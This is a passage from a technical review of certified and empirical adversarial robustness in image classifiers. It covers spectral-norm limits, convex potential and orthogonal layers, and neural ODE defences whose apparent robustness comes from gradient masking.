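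The loss function then determines the trade-off between accuracy and certified radius. Cross-entropy with temperature τ multiplies the score by τ before computing the loss. If a 1-Lipschitz score is zero on the boundary, it is at most 0.14 for a correctly classified image that lies 0.14 from the boundary. At τ = 1, the loss for that image is therefore at least 0.62, only slightly below the 0.69 for a score of zero. Classifying such images correctly reduces the loss so little that training may favor larger margins on other images instead. At τ = 100, the loss for the same image can fall below 10^−6, so classifying it correctly can reduce the loss substantially.

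Béthune and colleagues argue that the default of τ = 1 partly explains why 1-Lipschitz networks are considered inaccurate. With a better τ, a small network without skip connections reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10. As τ approaches zero, training maximises the average certified radius, counting the radii of misclassified images as negative. A few images far from the boundary can then outweigh many close to it, and Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can be wrong almost half the time even when the classes do not overlap.

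## Residual networks trained or built to limit growth

The product bound for an ordinary residual network is far too large to certify a useful radius. Training can reduce the bound by keeping the weight norms small, but no factor 1 + h_k L_k can fall below 1. The alternative is to design the block so that it cannot amplify a perturbation, whatever its weights.

### Penalties and projections on the weights

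Spectral norm regularisation, which Yoshida and Miyato proposed in 2017, adds a penalty of (λ/2)s² to the loss for each weight matrix W, where s is the spectral norm of W. Let v be the unit vector that W stretches most, and u the direction of Wv. With learning rate η, a gradient step on the penalty subtracts ηλs·uvᵀ from W. This lowers the largest singular value without changing the others, whereas weight decay shrinks all of them.

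Parseval networks, also from 2017, pull every singular value of a weight matrix W toward 1. After each training step, they replace W with (1 + r)W − rWWᵀW for some small r, which changes each singular value s to s + rs(1 − s²).

Farnia and colleagues rescale the whole matrix, but only if its norm exceeds a chosen limit β. The 2×2 matrix from the first section, with singular values 1.6 and 0.4, shows how the three updates differ:

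| Method | New matrix | Singular values after one update |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm penalty, ηλ = 0.1 | W − ηλs·uvᵀ | 1.44 and 0.40 |
| Parseval, r = 0.1 | (1 + r)W − rWWᵀW | 1.35 and 0.43 |
| Spectral normalisation, β = 1 | W / max(1, ‖W‖/β) | 1.00 and 0.25 |

A limit of β = 1 on every matrix keeps the product bound at 1 for any depth in a plain network, but in a residual network it still allows a factor of 2 per block, or 1.3 × 10^8 over 27 blocks. With two matrices per branch and h = 1, the factor per block is 1 + β², so certifying a radius of 0.14 at a margin of 2 would require a β of about 0.3. Parseval networks avoid the problem by replacing the sum in each block with a weighted average, (1 − a)x + aF(x), whose factor is at most 1 if L_k is at most 1. But the skip connection then multiplies its input by 1 − a, and He and colleagues found that halving the skip path in a 110-layer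 network nearly doubled the test error.

Farnia and colleagues did not aim for a certificate. They wanted to close the gap between accuracy on training images and on new images when both are under attack, and they chose β by testing four to six values on held-out images. For a residual network on CIFAR-10, without batch normalisation, the test accuracies were:

| Training and test conditions | Without the limit | With the limit |
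|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 80% | 83% |
| Multi-step attack, Euclidean norm | 49% | 55% |
| Multi-step attack, maximum norm | 44% | 53% |

The Euclidean perturbations were 5% as long as the average input. In both attack rows, the network trained on adversarial images. Without the limit, it fitted at least 98% of them, which left a lot of overfitting to correct. The limit made adversarial training with the Euclidean norm take 10% longer. In tests with AlexNet, normalisation alone improved robustness, adversarial training improved it more, and combining the two improved it most.

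In the same experiments, Farnia and colleagues also normalised the reshaped kernel instead of the convolution. With the limit β set to 1.6, the two convolutions of AlexNet ended up with true norms of 7.72 and 7.45, almost five times the limit. Accuracy under attack on held-out images was 55%, compared with 60% when they limited the true norms.

### Does depth matter, and do skip connections need tighter limits?

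Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff (2019), in *Robust Design of Deep Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, set a separate limit for each layer, using ideas from control theory. Write Δu for the change in a layer's input and Δy for the change in its output. They want every layer to satisfy

Δu·Δy ≥ δ‖Δy‖² + ν‖Δu‖²

for chosen numbers δ and ν. If δ is positive and ν is not negative, the layer amplifies perturbations by at most 1/δ. They claim that a layer meets the condition whenever

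‖W‖ ≤ 1/δ² + 2|ν|/δ

and that, if the layers' values fit together in the right way, the whole network satisfies

‖Δy‖² ≤ (1/δ² + 2ν/δ) ε²

with a δ and ν of its own. The number of layers does not appear in this formula. Rahnama and colleagues conclude that in plain networks an attack's success does not depend on depth, and that the first and last layers matter most.

The claim about single layers is false when ν is positive. A layer whose weights are all zero meets any limit on the norm but fails the condition, because the left side is zero and the right side is ν‖Δu‖², which is positive for any nonzero perturbation. Small weights cannot guarantee the condition because a positive ν requires the layer to pass on some of every perturbation. The dot product Δu·Δy is also defined only if the layer's input and output have the same number of entries, but the paper's network for handwritten digits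 has layers of 50, 20 and 10 units.

The paper's own settings show that depth can matter. One version of the digit network has norm limits of 1.76, 2.46 and 1.01, which multiply to 4.4. A version of AlexNet has the same limits but three middle layers at 2.46 instead of one, which raises the product to 26. Growth can reach these products if each layer stretches the perturbation in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Yet the formula gives a limit of 1.22 for the shallower network and 1.13 for the deeper one. The formula omits depth only because it requires the layers to fit together, and that requirement gets harder to meet as amplifying layers are added.

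The digit network does not meet the theorem's condition either, which is that a certain matrix must be positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive. In the worked example, the top left 2×2 block of this matrix has rows (0.03, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.24). The block's determinant is −0.21, so the matrix is not positive definite.

Measurements confirm that the bound fails. In another version of the digit network, with δ = 0.89 and ν = 0.28, adversarial perturbations of size ε = 0.1 changed the output by 0.244 on average, above the formula's limit of 0.138. Rahnama and colleagues report that the network stays within a limit of 0.435, but they get that number by multiplying by √ε instead of ε, which makes the limit too large. The regularisation still clearly reduced the effect of the attack, which changed the output of an ordinary network by 1.233.

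Their claim about skip connections is partly right. A plain layer with a norm of up to 1.1 increases the length of a perturbation by at most a factor of 1.1, while the product bound guarantees the same for a residual block only if h_k L_k is at most 0.1. But a block can exceed that limit without making perturbations grow. For example, the block x − 2x has a branch with L_k = 2 and leaves the length of every perturbation unchanged.

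The experiments did not apply the tighter limits. In a residual network for photographs of house numbers, the matrices inside the blocks had a limit of 2.06, compared with 2.08 for the first layer and 1.80 for the last. Under a 100-step attack with perturbations of Euclidean norm 0.4, accuracy was 48.6% with these limits and 43.1% with ordinary training. ResNet-50 on ImageNet gained about four percentage points against a single-step attack. Norm limits can evidently help somewhat even when the theory behind them does not hold.

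### The convex potential layer

As an earlier section showed, a residual block cannot amplify perturbations if its branch is minus the gradient of a convex function and the step size is at most 2/L. Meunier and colleagues turned this into a layer that one can train without any penalty on the weights. They start from the convex function

f(x) = Σ φ(w_i·x + b_i)

where φ is convex and its derivative σ is an activation function such as ReLU. If the vectors w_i are the rows of W, the gradient of f is Wᵀσ(Wx + b). Its Lipschitz constant is at most ‖W‖² when σ is 1-Lipschitz, so the largest step that is sure to be safe is 2/‖W‖². The result is the convex potential layer:

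z = x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀσ(Wx + b)

As in ResNet-S, the layer multiplies the difference between two inputs by a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between −1 and 1, so it is 1-Lipschitz. With ReLU, the layer is a ResNet-S block without its final ReLU, where A = √2 W/‖W‖. Zhang and Schaeffer only encouraged a small ‖A‖, whereas dividing by ‖W‖² here enforces the limit during training.

The product bound does not reflect this, because it bounds the branch by (2/‖W‖²)‖W‖‖W‖ = 2 and so gives every layer a factor of 3, whatever its weights. The largest network of Meunier and colleagues has 135 such layers, so its product bound exceeds 10^64, while the true factor is at most 1. They change the number of features without breaking this guarantee by adding channels filled with zeros or dropping features.

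With a single row w, b = 0 and ReLU, the layer leaves x unchanged if w·x is negative and reflects x in the plane perpendicular to w if w·x is positive. Two points on the same side of that plane stay the same distance apart, and two points on opposite sides end up on the same side, no further apart than before.

With more rows, the layer can also lose information. Where every unit is active, it multiplies a direction that W stretches by s by

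1 − 2s²/‖W‖²

The layer reverses the direction that W stretches most, eliminates one with s = ‖W‖/√2, and hardly changes one with a very small s. Meunier and colleagues also point out that linear layers of this kind cannot represent some 1-Lipschitz linear maps at any depth.

The guarantee depends on knowing ‖W‖. Meunier and colleagues estimate it with power iteration, using one round per training step and 100 rounds per layer before they compute certificates. Power iteration can underestimate the norm, which makes the step slightly too long. In tests by Delattre and colleagues, the average error after 100 rounds was 0.14%. An error of that size would let a layer amplify a perturbation by up to 0.6%, so 135 layers could double it. The real error is probably much smaller, because each layer keeps its estimate of the most-stretched direction from one training step to the next. For a strict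 guarantee, ‖W‖ could be replaced by an upper bound, for example from Gram iteration, since a shorter step is always safe.

### A step size for every hidden unit

The convex potential layer uses one step size for all hidden units, set by the largest singular value of W. For example, if W = diag(10, 0.1) and b = 0, the step size is 2/100. When both features are positive, the layer flips the sign of the first and shrinks the second by only 0.02%.

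Araujo and colleagues (2023) derived a more flexible layer from the semidefinite condition:

z = x − 2WᵀT⁻¹σ(Wx + b)

Here T is a diagonal matrix with one positive entry per hidden unit, and T − WWᵀ must have no negative eigenvalues. Choosing T = ‖W‖²I gives the convex potential layer. In the example, T = diag(100, 0.01) also meets this condition, and with this choice the layer reverses both features.

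The proof takes a few lines. Write Δv = Wδ for the change before the activation and Δφ for the change after it. The squared length of the output difference is

‖δ‖² − 4 Δv·T⁻¹Δφ + 4 Δφ·T⁻¹WWᵀT⁻¹Δφ

Replacing WWᵀ with T can only increase the last term, which then becomes 4 Δφ·T⁻¹Δφ. What remains is ‖δ‖² minus

4 Σ Δφ_i (Δv_i − Δφ_i)/T_i

and no term of this sum is negative, because each Δφ_i is Δv_i times a number between 0 and 1.

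T is valid if each entry is the sum of the absolute values in the matching row of WWᵀ. This requires no power iteration, so it also avoids underestimated norms.

### Branches with several layers

In both layers, the branch has one hidden layer, and its second matrix is tied to the transpose of the first. In *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) wanted deeper branches with freer weights. Their block computes Ax + Bw_n, where A is the skip-connection matrix, B is the last matrix of the branch, and the hidden layers are w_1 = σ(C_1 x + b_1), w_2 = σ(C_2 w_1 + b_2) and so on up to w_n.

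The semidefinite condition explains where the transpose comes from. With ReLU and one hidden layer, a block has Lipschitz constant at most 𝓛 if, for some positive diagonal matrix Λ, the symmetric matrix with blocks

[[𝓛²I − AᵀA, −(C_1ᵀΛ + AᵀB)], [−(ΛC_1 + BᵀA), 2Λ − BᵀB]]

has no negative eigenvalues. With an identity skip connection and 𝓛 = 1, the top left block is zero. A symmetric matrix with a zero on its diagonal and a nonzero entry elsewhere in that row always has a negative eigenvalue, so the top right block must be zero too. This forces B = −C_1ᵀΛ, which is the layer of Araujo and colleagues with T = 2Λ⁻¹.

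With two or more hidden layers, C_1ᵀΛ_1 and AᵀB are in different columns and can't cancel, so both must be zero and the branch contributes nothing. For ReLU, the semidefinite condition therefore cannot certify a constant of 1 for any useful deep branch with an identity skip connection.

This is a weakness of the condition, since such blocks do exist. For example, x − ReLU(ReLU(x)) equals x − ReLU(x), which is 1-Lipschitz. The smallest constant that the condition can prove for the two-layer form is √(4/3), or about 1.15, compared with 2 from the product bound. One can check this value by taking weights of t_1 = 2/3 and t_2 = 2 for the two ReLUs. The gap between the two sides of the condition is then a perfect square,

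(Δx − 2Δφ_1 + 3Δφ_2)²/3

and so is never negative.

For deeper branches, Juston and colleagues factor the large matrix of the condition as LDLᵀ. L is lower triangular with identity blocks on its diagonal, and D consists of separate blocks along the diagonal. The whole matrix is positive definite exactly when every block of D is, so one can deal with the layers in turn. For ReLU, the first two blocks are

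D_1 = 𝓛²I − AᵀA

D_2 = 2Λ_1 − Λ_1C_1D_1⁻¹C_1ᵀΛ_1

The first requires the norm of the skip connection, ‖A‖, to be below 𝓛. The second limits C_1, and the limit gets tighter as ‖A‖ approaches 𝓛. A stronger skip connection therefore requires a weaker branch. For every block to have a constant of 1, the skip connection must shrink its input slightly in each block.

The formula they give for the last block of D contains a mistake. Two contributions add up before being squared, one from the skip connection and one from the last hidden layer, but the formula includes only the two squares and omits the cross terms. The omission can certify a block that breaks the limit. Take

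0.71x + 0.4 ReLU(ReLU(x))

where 0.71 stands for √½. It multiplies differences between positive inputs by 1.11. With 𝓛 = 1 and Λ_1 = Λ_2 = 0.5, the first two blocks of D are 0.5 and the formula gives 0.02 for the third, so the block appears to pass. With the cross terms, the third is about −0.55. The approach itself is sound, but an implementation has to include these terms.

Juston and colleagues report accuracies 3% to 13% higher than those obtained with Araujo and colleagues' layers on 121 datasets from the UCI collection. The datasets are tables of measurements, so the result doesn't show how well networks with deep branches would classify images.

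### Linear branches and reflections

LiResNet, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the nonlinearity from the residual branch. Each block x + Wx then applies a single matrix, I + W, whose norm can be computed directly with the methods for convolutions instead of bounded with the triangle inequality. The activations have to go between the blocks, so the skip connections no longer carry features past them, and each block with its activation is equivalent to an ordinary layer with weights I + W. The residual form still matters for training, because each block starts close to the identity when W is initially small. The bound for the whole network multiplies the norms of the matrices I + W, so it can still be loose when neighbouring blocks stretch different directions.

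Orthogonal layers preserve the length of every perturbation. Two of the designs that Meunier and colleagues used for comparison start from an antisymmetric matrix A. The Cayley layer uses (I − A)⁻¹(I + A), which corresponds to the midpoint rule from the section on shrinking perturbations. Skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC) approximate the matrix exponential of A with the first few terms of its series.

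The block reflector orthogonal layers of Lai and colleagues (2025) build on the matrix

I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

which reverses every vector in the space spanned by the columns of V and leaves perpendicular vectors unchanged. With one column, it is the reflection that the convex potential layer applies to positive inputs. The formula looks like a residual block with a linear branch, and the product bound would give it a factor of 3, but its norm is exactly 1. The inverse corrects for the lengths of the columns and the angles between them, so every direction in the space gets a full reflection. A convex potential layer with a linear activation would reverse only the most-stretched direction completely.

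### Certified accuracy

The certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least r. For a 1-Lipschitz network and r = 36/255, the margin has to exceed √2 × 36/255, or about 0.20. In 2021, Meunier and colleagues compared convex potential networks with orthogonal ones. On CIFAR-10, the percentages were:

| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
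|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex potential, 27 layers | 75.6 | 62.3 | 46.9 | 32.2 |
| Convex potential, 135 layers | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| Cayley | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| SOC-20 | 78.0 | 62.7 | 46.0 | 30.3 |
| SOC-20 with extra techniques | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |

The extra techniques in the last row are a different activation, a normalised last layer and a training term that rewards large certified radii. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the results were much lower:

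| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex potential, 27 layers | 44.0 | 29.9 | 19.1 | 11.0 |
| Convex potential, 135 layers | 47.8 | 33.4 | 20.9 | 12.6 |
| Cayley | 43.3 | 29.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| SOC-20 | 48.3 | 34.4 | 22.7 | 14.2 |
| SOC-20 with extra techniques | 47.8 | 34.8 | 23.7 | 15.8 |

These certificates cover every perturbation within the radius, for networks whose product bound would certify nothing. However, obtaining them substantially reduced clean accuracy. The ordinary 110-layer network of He and colleagues classified about 93% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, 15 percentage points more than the best network in the table.

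Making the network larger improved certified accuracy only slightly. The 135-layer network is also wider than the 27-layer one, and each pass through the training data took 163 seconds instead of 22, but its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 2.1 points higher at 36/255 and 0.8 points higher at 108/255. Meunier and colleagues also trained convex potential networks of up to 1,000 layers without batch normalisation. Training remained stable, but the extra depth did not improve accuracy.

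The loss function made a clearer difference. Meunier and colleagues varied the margin it targets on the training images. A larger target margin reduced clean accuracy but preserved more accuracy at large radii, both certified and under attack. Béthune and colleagues control the same trade-off with the temperature of the cross-entropy loss.

Certified accuracy can also understate how robust a network is. Under a 10-step gradient attack with perturbations of Euclidean norm 0.8 on CIFAR-10, the 27-layer convex potential network was more than ten percentage points more accurate than a 10-layer SOC network, although the two had nearly equal certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. Meunier and colleagues suggest that their layers often shrink perturbations, so the network's true Lipschitz constant is below the bound of 1 used in the certificate. SOC's orthogonal layers preserve length, so its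 constant should be closer to 1. But a 10-step attack may miss some adversarial perturbations, so part of the difference could come from the attack working less well on one of the networks.

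## Stability-inspired networks under attack

Some networks come with a stability argument but no known Lipschitz bound small enough to certify a useful radius. Researchers therefore judge their robustness by their accuracy under attack. These tests can only overestimate robustness, because an attack may miss an adversarial perturbation, and they overestimated it badly for several of these networks.

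Most of these networks are neural ODEs. A neural ODE replaces a stack of residual blocks with a differential equation dx/dt = F(x, t), where F is a small trained network. A numerical solver computes the features at a final time T. If the solver is the forward Euler method with a fixed step size, the neural ODE becomes a residual network whose blocks share their weights.

### From stable dynamics to a correct prediction

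The usual argument is that stable dynamics keep the change in the final features small, so the prediction stays correct. This argument usually lacks the numbers that both steps need. Under a typical theorem, for every δ > 0 there is some ε > 0 such that input perturbations smaller than ε change the features by less than δ, however long the network runs. A network that multiplies perturbations by up to a billion also satisfies this, with ε = δ/10^9. Even if ε is known, one needs the margin to tell whether a feature change of δ could alter the prediction.

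Some stability results hold only in the limit of infinite time. Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025) point out in *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* that two solutions that eventually converge can still be arbitrarily far apart at the finite time when the classifier receives the features.

Other results hold only near an equilibrium, a point where F is zero and the features stop moving. In the continuous version of an earlier example, dx/dt = x − x³, the points 1 and −1 are stable equilibria, but a perturbation of −0.2 moves the input 0.1 into the other class. Running the network for longer doesn't help, because no solution crosses zero, the boundary between the classes.

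A longer run does make the attack harder to compute. At the input 0.1, the derivative of the final feature with respect to the input is about 2.5 at T = 1, 2 × 10^−6 at T = 10 and 8 × 10^−50 at T = 60. Single-precision arithmetic rounds the last value to zero, so an attack that follows the gradient leaves the input unchanged. The classifier then looks robust, although a perturbation of 0.2 still changes its prediction. Such false robustness, caused by gradients that attacks cannot use, is called gradient masking.

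### Curves that never cross

Yan, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, compared neural ODEs with ordinary convolutional networks of about the same size. Both had the same layers before and after the part under study. In the ordinary network that part was a residual block, while the neural ODE ran for T = 1 in Euler steps of 0.1. They trained all the networks on clean and noisy images, then attacked them with a multi-step gradient attack, which takes many small gradient steps and keeps the image within the allowed distance of the original. The table gives the percentage of initially correct predictions that survived:

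| Images and limit per pixel | Ordinary network | Neural ODE | TisODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.2 | 32.9 | 64.7 | 67.4 |
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 13.2 |
| House numbers, 5/255 | 14.0 | 27.2 | 28.2 |
| Ten ImageNet classes, 5/255 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 14.5 |

TisODE is their own variant of the neural ODE. On the ImageNet classes, the plain neural ODE leads by about one point, which is no more than the variation between training runs.

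Yan and colleagues attributed the results to the fact that two solutions of a differential equation never cross if F is Lipschitz. With a single feature, a perturbed solution therefore stays between its neighbours, but the neighbours can move apart. For example, the solutions of dx/dt = 5x never cross, yet the distance between them grows by a factor of 148 by T = 1. With two or more features, a solution can also go around its neighbours, so they don't confine it. A residual block with h_k L_k < 1 also never maps two different inputs to the same output, so the property isn't specific to differential equations.

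TisODE removes the dependence of F on time and penalises movement of the features between T and 2T. If a perturbed input lies further along the clean input's curve, its output is the point the clean features would reach slightly after T, and the penalty keeps that point close to the clean output. But this covers only perturbations along a single curve in a space with thousands of dimensions, and an attacker can choose any other direction.

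Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, give a counterexample in which F is zero everywhere, so the penalty is zero but every perturbation passes through unchanged. They also tested both designs on CIFAR-100 with AutoAttack, a standard combination of three gradient-based attacks and one that uses no gradients. With perturbations of Euclidean norm 0.5, accuracy was 1.33% for the plain neural ODE and 4.06% for TisODE.

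### A neural ODE that attacks barely affect

Chu and colleagues reported much larger gains. They expected neural ODEs to be naturally robust because of their small steps, and compared one with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 69.94% for the neural ODE and 89.60% for ResNet-50. Under attack, the percentages were:

| Network and attack | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
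| Neural ODE, single-step | 60.70 | 60.65 | 60.67 | 60.67 |
| Neural ODE, 40-step | 59.15 | 56.93 | 53.58 | 49.53 |
| ResNet-50, single-step | 4.65 | 4.16 | 3.60 | 3.26 |
| ResNet-50, 40-step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neural ODE's accuracy under the single-step attack hardly changes when the perturbation is 2.5 times as large. This is a warning sign of gradient masking. If the gradient pointed toward the class boundary, a larger step in its direction should push more images across.

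On handwritten digits, the attacks missed most of the successful perturbations. With a limit of 0.5 per pixel, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey. Any classifier must then give them all the same label, which is correct for at most about 11% of the test images. Yet Chu and colleagues measured the neural ODE's accuracy at 97.48% under the single-step attack and 75.23% under the 40-step attack. The 40-step attack missed some perturbations partly because 40 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by only 0.4, so it could not reach every allowed image from its random starting point. But the same attack reduced ResNet-50 to 0%, so the neural ODE must also have made successful perturbations harder to find.

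They also tried the Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted labels. It starts from a large perturbation that causes a misclassification, then shrinks the perturbation while keeping the image misclassified. On CIFAR-10, they write that the neural ODE "also fails" against this attack, although the neural ODE did better than ResNet-50 at larger perturbations. The attack had almost no effect on the digit network, but the attack was limited to 1,000 queries per image.

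The experiment does not show which part of the network masks the gradients. If the CIFAR-10 network's dynamics contract, its run to T = 500 was long enough for gradients to vanish, as in the example above. The adaptive solver, which chooses its own step sizes, could also be the cause.

### Adaptive solvers and gradient masking

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, tested the role of the solver on a network of their own design. Its blocks keep two sets of features, x and z, which follow the equations

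dx/dt = σ(−Wᵀz − γx)

dz/dt = σ(Wx − γz)

where σ is the activation and γ is a damping factor. Without the activation and the damping, the combined weight matrix is antisymmetric, so the exact solution preserves the length of every perturbation. With them, Huang and colleagues claim stability whenever γ is positive and σ is strictly increasing.

This theorem does not provide a certificate. Its proof infers from the eigenvalues of the Jacobian that the features cannot grow, but the earlier example with antisymmetric weights and changing activation slopes showed that this inference is invalid. The theorem also does not give the size of the perturbation that the network tolerates. The experiments used γ = 0, so the tested networks did not meet the theorem's conditions.

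SONet uses these blocks throughout, while SOBlock uses one only in place of the first layer of a 10-layer residual network. Huang and colleagues trained both on clean CIFAR-10 images. For comparison, they trained the residual network with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images. With perturbations of up to 0.031 per pixel, or about 8/255, the accuracies in percent were:

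| Test | SONet | SOBlock | Residual network with TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 89.36 | 91.57 | 76.29 |
| 20-step gradient attack | 61.62 | 62.35 | 45.24 |
| 1,000-step gradient attack | 24.25 | 55.43 | 44.70 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 11.20 | 0 | 39.77 |
| SPSA | 15.10 | 11.68 | 65.97 |

In the 20-step test, both new networks appear more robust than the adversarially trained TRADES network and have much higher clean accuracy. With 1,000 steps, SONet falls below the TRADES network, but SOBlock stays ahead of it. Only the last two attacks in the table, Carlini–Wagner and SPSA, put both new networks far below the TRADES network. Carlini–Wagner follows the gradients of differences between class scores instead of the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. SPSA uses no gradients and estimates the slope from the network's outputs at randomly shifted images. This provides less information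 than a gradient, so SPSA should do less damage than a gradient attack, as it does against the TRADES network. Against SONet and SOBlock, it does more damage than 1,000 gradient steps, which is strong evidence that these two networks' gradients are misleading.

To find the cause, Huang and colleagues put the SOBlock into a larger network and changed the solver. With fixed steps of size 1, accuracy under the 20-step attack was 0% for both the Euler method and a more accurate fourth-order method. With three adaptive solvers, it was between 58% and 71%. A plain neural ODE also scored 0% with fixed steps, and 36% to 43% with an adaptive solver.

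An adaptive solver computes each step in two ways and uses the difference between the results to estimate the error. If the error is too large, it repeats the step with a smaller step size. Otherwise it accepts the step and adjusts the size of the next one. The step sizes therefore depend on the image and change as the attack modifies it. In one example, the solver's first step shrank from 0.262 to 0.244 over 1,000 attack iterations. Huang and colleagues argue that these changes distort the gradients enough to defeat the attack.

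The evidence for masking is stronger than the evidence for this mechanism. For the most accurate of the three solvers, making the error tolerance 100 times stricter lowered accuracy under the 20-step attack only from 71.20% to 63.87%. If numerical error were the main cause, one would expect a larger drop. The networks with different solvers were also trained separately, so they differ in their weights as well as their solvers. A cleaner test would compute the attack on a fixed-step version of one trained network and apply it to the adaptive version. The mechanism also can't explain the results of Yan and colleagues, because their solver used fixed steps.

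### Implicit steps and corrected trajectories

In 2020, Li, He and Lin proposed skip connections based on the implicit Euler method, which is more stable than the forward method. According to Huang and colleagues, that work considered only adversarially trained networks, so it does not show that the skip connections provide robustness by themselves. Meunier and colleagues add that the approach has no provable guarantee, and say Li, He and Lin justify it by arguing that the numerical scheme makes gradient attacks harder to compute. That argument supports gradient masking at least as much as robustness.

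Implicit steps reliably shrink perturbations only if the branch pulls points together, and a cheap approximation can lose even that benefit. Chu and colleagues note that the blocks of PolyNet, an image network from 2017, compute

x + F(x) + F(F(x))

which matches the first three terms of a series for the implicit step. For F(x) = −4x, the exact implicit step divides every difference by 5. The three terms give 1 − 4 + 16 = 13, so the approximation multiplies every difference by 13.

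Chen and colleagues (2021) proposed another defence, which corrects the features while the network runs. They assumed that an adversarial perturbation grows from layer to layer, much as errors did in Liao and colleagues' measurements. At each layer, the defence uses gradient descent to find an offset that moves the features closer to a low-dimensional set representing normal features. Chen and colleagues reported 34.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 2/255. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked the network together with its correction procedure and measured 5.6%. The network without the corrections scored 0%, and the corrections made each prediction take 59 times as long.

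### Stable equilibria

Kang and colleagues tried to place the features of each image close to a stable equilibrium, so that the dynamics would pull the features of a perturbed image back towards it. Their design, SODEF, puts a neural ODE layer between a feature extractor and the final linear layer. During training, one penalty keeps F close to zero at the extracted features. Two others favour a Jacobian whose diagonal entries are negative and larger in absolute value than the other entries in their row combined. If every row meets this condition, all eigenvalues have negative real parts. However, the penalties sum over the rows, so some rows can fail the condition while others compensate.

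This design can't make every image's features a stable equilibrium. If F were zero throughout a region, the features there would not move, so nothing would pull a perturbed point back. Kang and colleagues prove a version of this and aim instead for a limited number of equilibria with the features nearby. The theory does not give the size of the neighbourhood that each equilibrium protects, and a perturbed point fully returns to equilibrium only in infinite time. They address the distance between classes by fixing the final layer so that the directions for different classes are as far apart as possible. In a test on handwritten digits, this change alone raised TisODE's accuracy under a multi-step attack from 0.4% to 20.2%.

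SODEF's most striking result is on CIFAR-100, where it kept 79.10% accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of Euclidean norm 0.5. Accuracy under attack depended heavily on the running time T, rising from 4.33% at T = 6 to 30.66% at T = 7 and 78.80% at T = 8, while clean accuracy stayed at about 88%. Vanishing gradients could produce this pattern, as they do for dx/dt = x − x³.

AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack to catch such cases, but here it was too weak to help. When the same feature extractor was used without a neural ODE, it kept 84.52% accuracy under the gradient-free attack but 0% under the full AutoAttack. SODEF's 86.75% accuracy under the gradient-free attack is therefore not evidence of robustness.

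On CIFAR-10, images that Kang and colleagues computed on an ordinary ResNet-18 fooled SODEF more often than images computed on SODEF itself. Accuracy under the multi-step attack was 34% with the transferred images and 55.59% with the direct attack. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one who must use a substitute. Kang and colleagues acknowledge gradient masking as a possible reason for the discrepancy.

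They also added SODEF to a network trained with TRADES and reported that accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 53.69% to 57.76% at 8/255. Croce and colleagues re-tested this version. They computed perturbations on the TRADES network alone and applied them to the combined network. AutoAttack is poorly suited to such transfers, because it returns the clean image whenever it fails to fool the first network and stops improving a perturbation once it succeeds. They therefore used an attack that keeps increasing the loss on every image. On 1,000 test images, the accuracies in percent were:

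| Network and attack | 8/255 per pixel | Euclidean norm 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES alone, AutoAttack | 53.9 | 59.1 |
| With SODEF, transferred AutoAttack | 60.9 | 66.8 |
| With SODEF, stronger transferred attack | 52.2 | 58.2 |

The stronger attack removes the whole improvement. The remaining differences of about one or two points are too small to show that SODEF makes the network less robust, but there is no sign that it helps. Croce and colleagues did not re-test the CIFAR-100 network.

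### Penalties for contraction

More recent work aims for contraction, which brings solutions together from the start instead of only eventually. Zakwan and colleagues penalise a neural ODE when the symmetric part of its Jacobian has eigenvalues that are not negative enough. They define contraction at rate ρ to mean that every perturbation stays within e^(−ρt) times its initial size, but their condition guarantees only e^(−ρt/2). For example, dx/dt = −0.6x meets their condition for ρ = 1, although differences between solutions shrink only as e^(−0.6t).

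With either rate, if a network satisfied the condition at every input, its neural ODE part would have a Lipschitz constant below 1, so the network could have a certificate. But the penalty acts only at the features that training images pass through, so it encourages contraction near those features without guaranteeing it elsewhere. A solver's finite steps would also have to be short enough not to overshoot.

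A second version of the penalty avoids computing Jacobians. For a branch σ(Wx + b) whose activation has slopes between 0.1 and 1, the penalty pushes each diagonal entry of W to be negative and more than five times as large in magnitude as all the other entries in its row and column combined. In a convolution, the diagonal entries are the centre weights that connect each channel to itself. Such a branch mostly pulls each feature toward a fixed value, which limits what it can compute. Zakwan and colleagues also describe enforcing the condition by adjusting the diagonal, which would make the contraction global. The condition doesn't cover ReLU, whose slope can be zero.

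The penalties reportedly raised average accuracy under attack by up to 30% compared with ordinary neural ODEs in tests on small greyscale images of digits and clothing. Ordinary neural ODEs are an easy baseline to beat, given their results under AutoAttack and with fixed-step solvers.

*Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025) considers a constant C that limits how much the whole neural ODE can amplify a perturbation. Requiring C < 1 lowers accuracy, so the method changes the weights as little as possible to bring C to a moderate value above 1. A proved value of C could support a certificate even when C is above 1. For example, with C = 5, a margin of 2 and norm 1 for all other layers, the certified radius would be 0.28. The reported robustness is better than with earlier ways of stabilising neural ODEs, and accuracy is competitive.

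### Comparison with adversarial training

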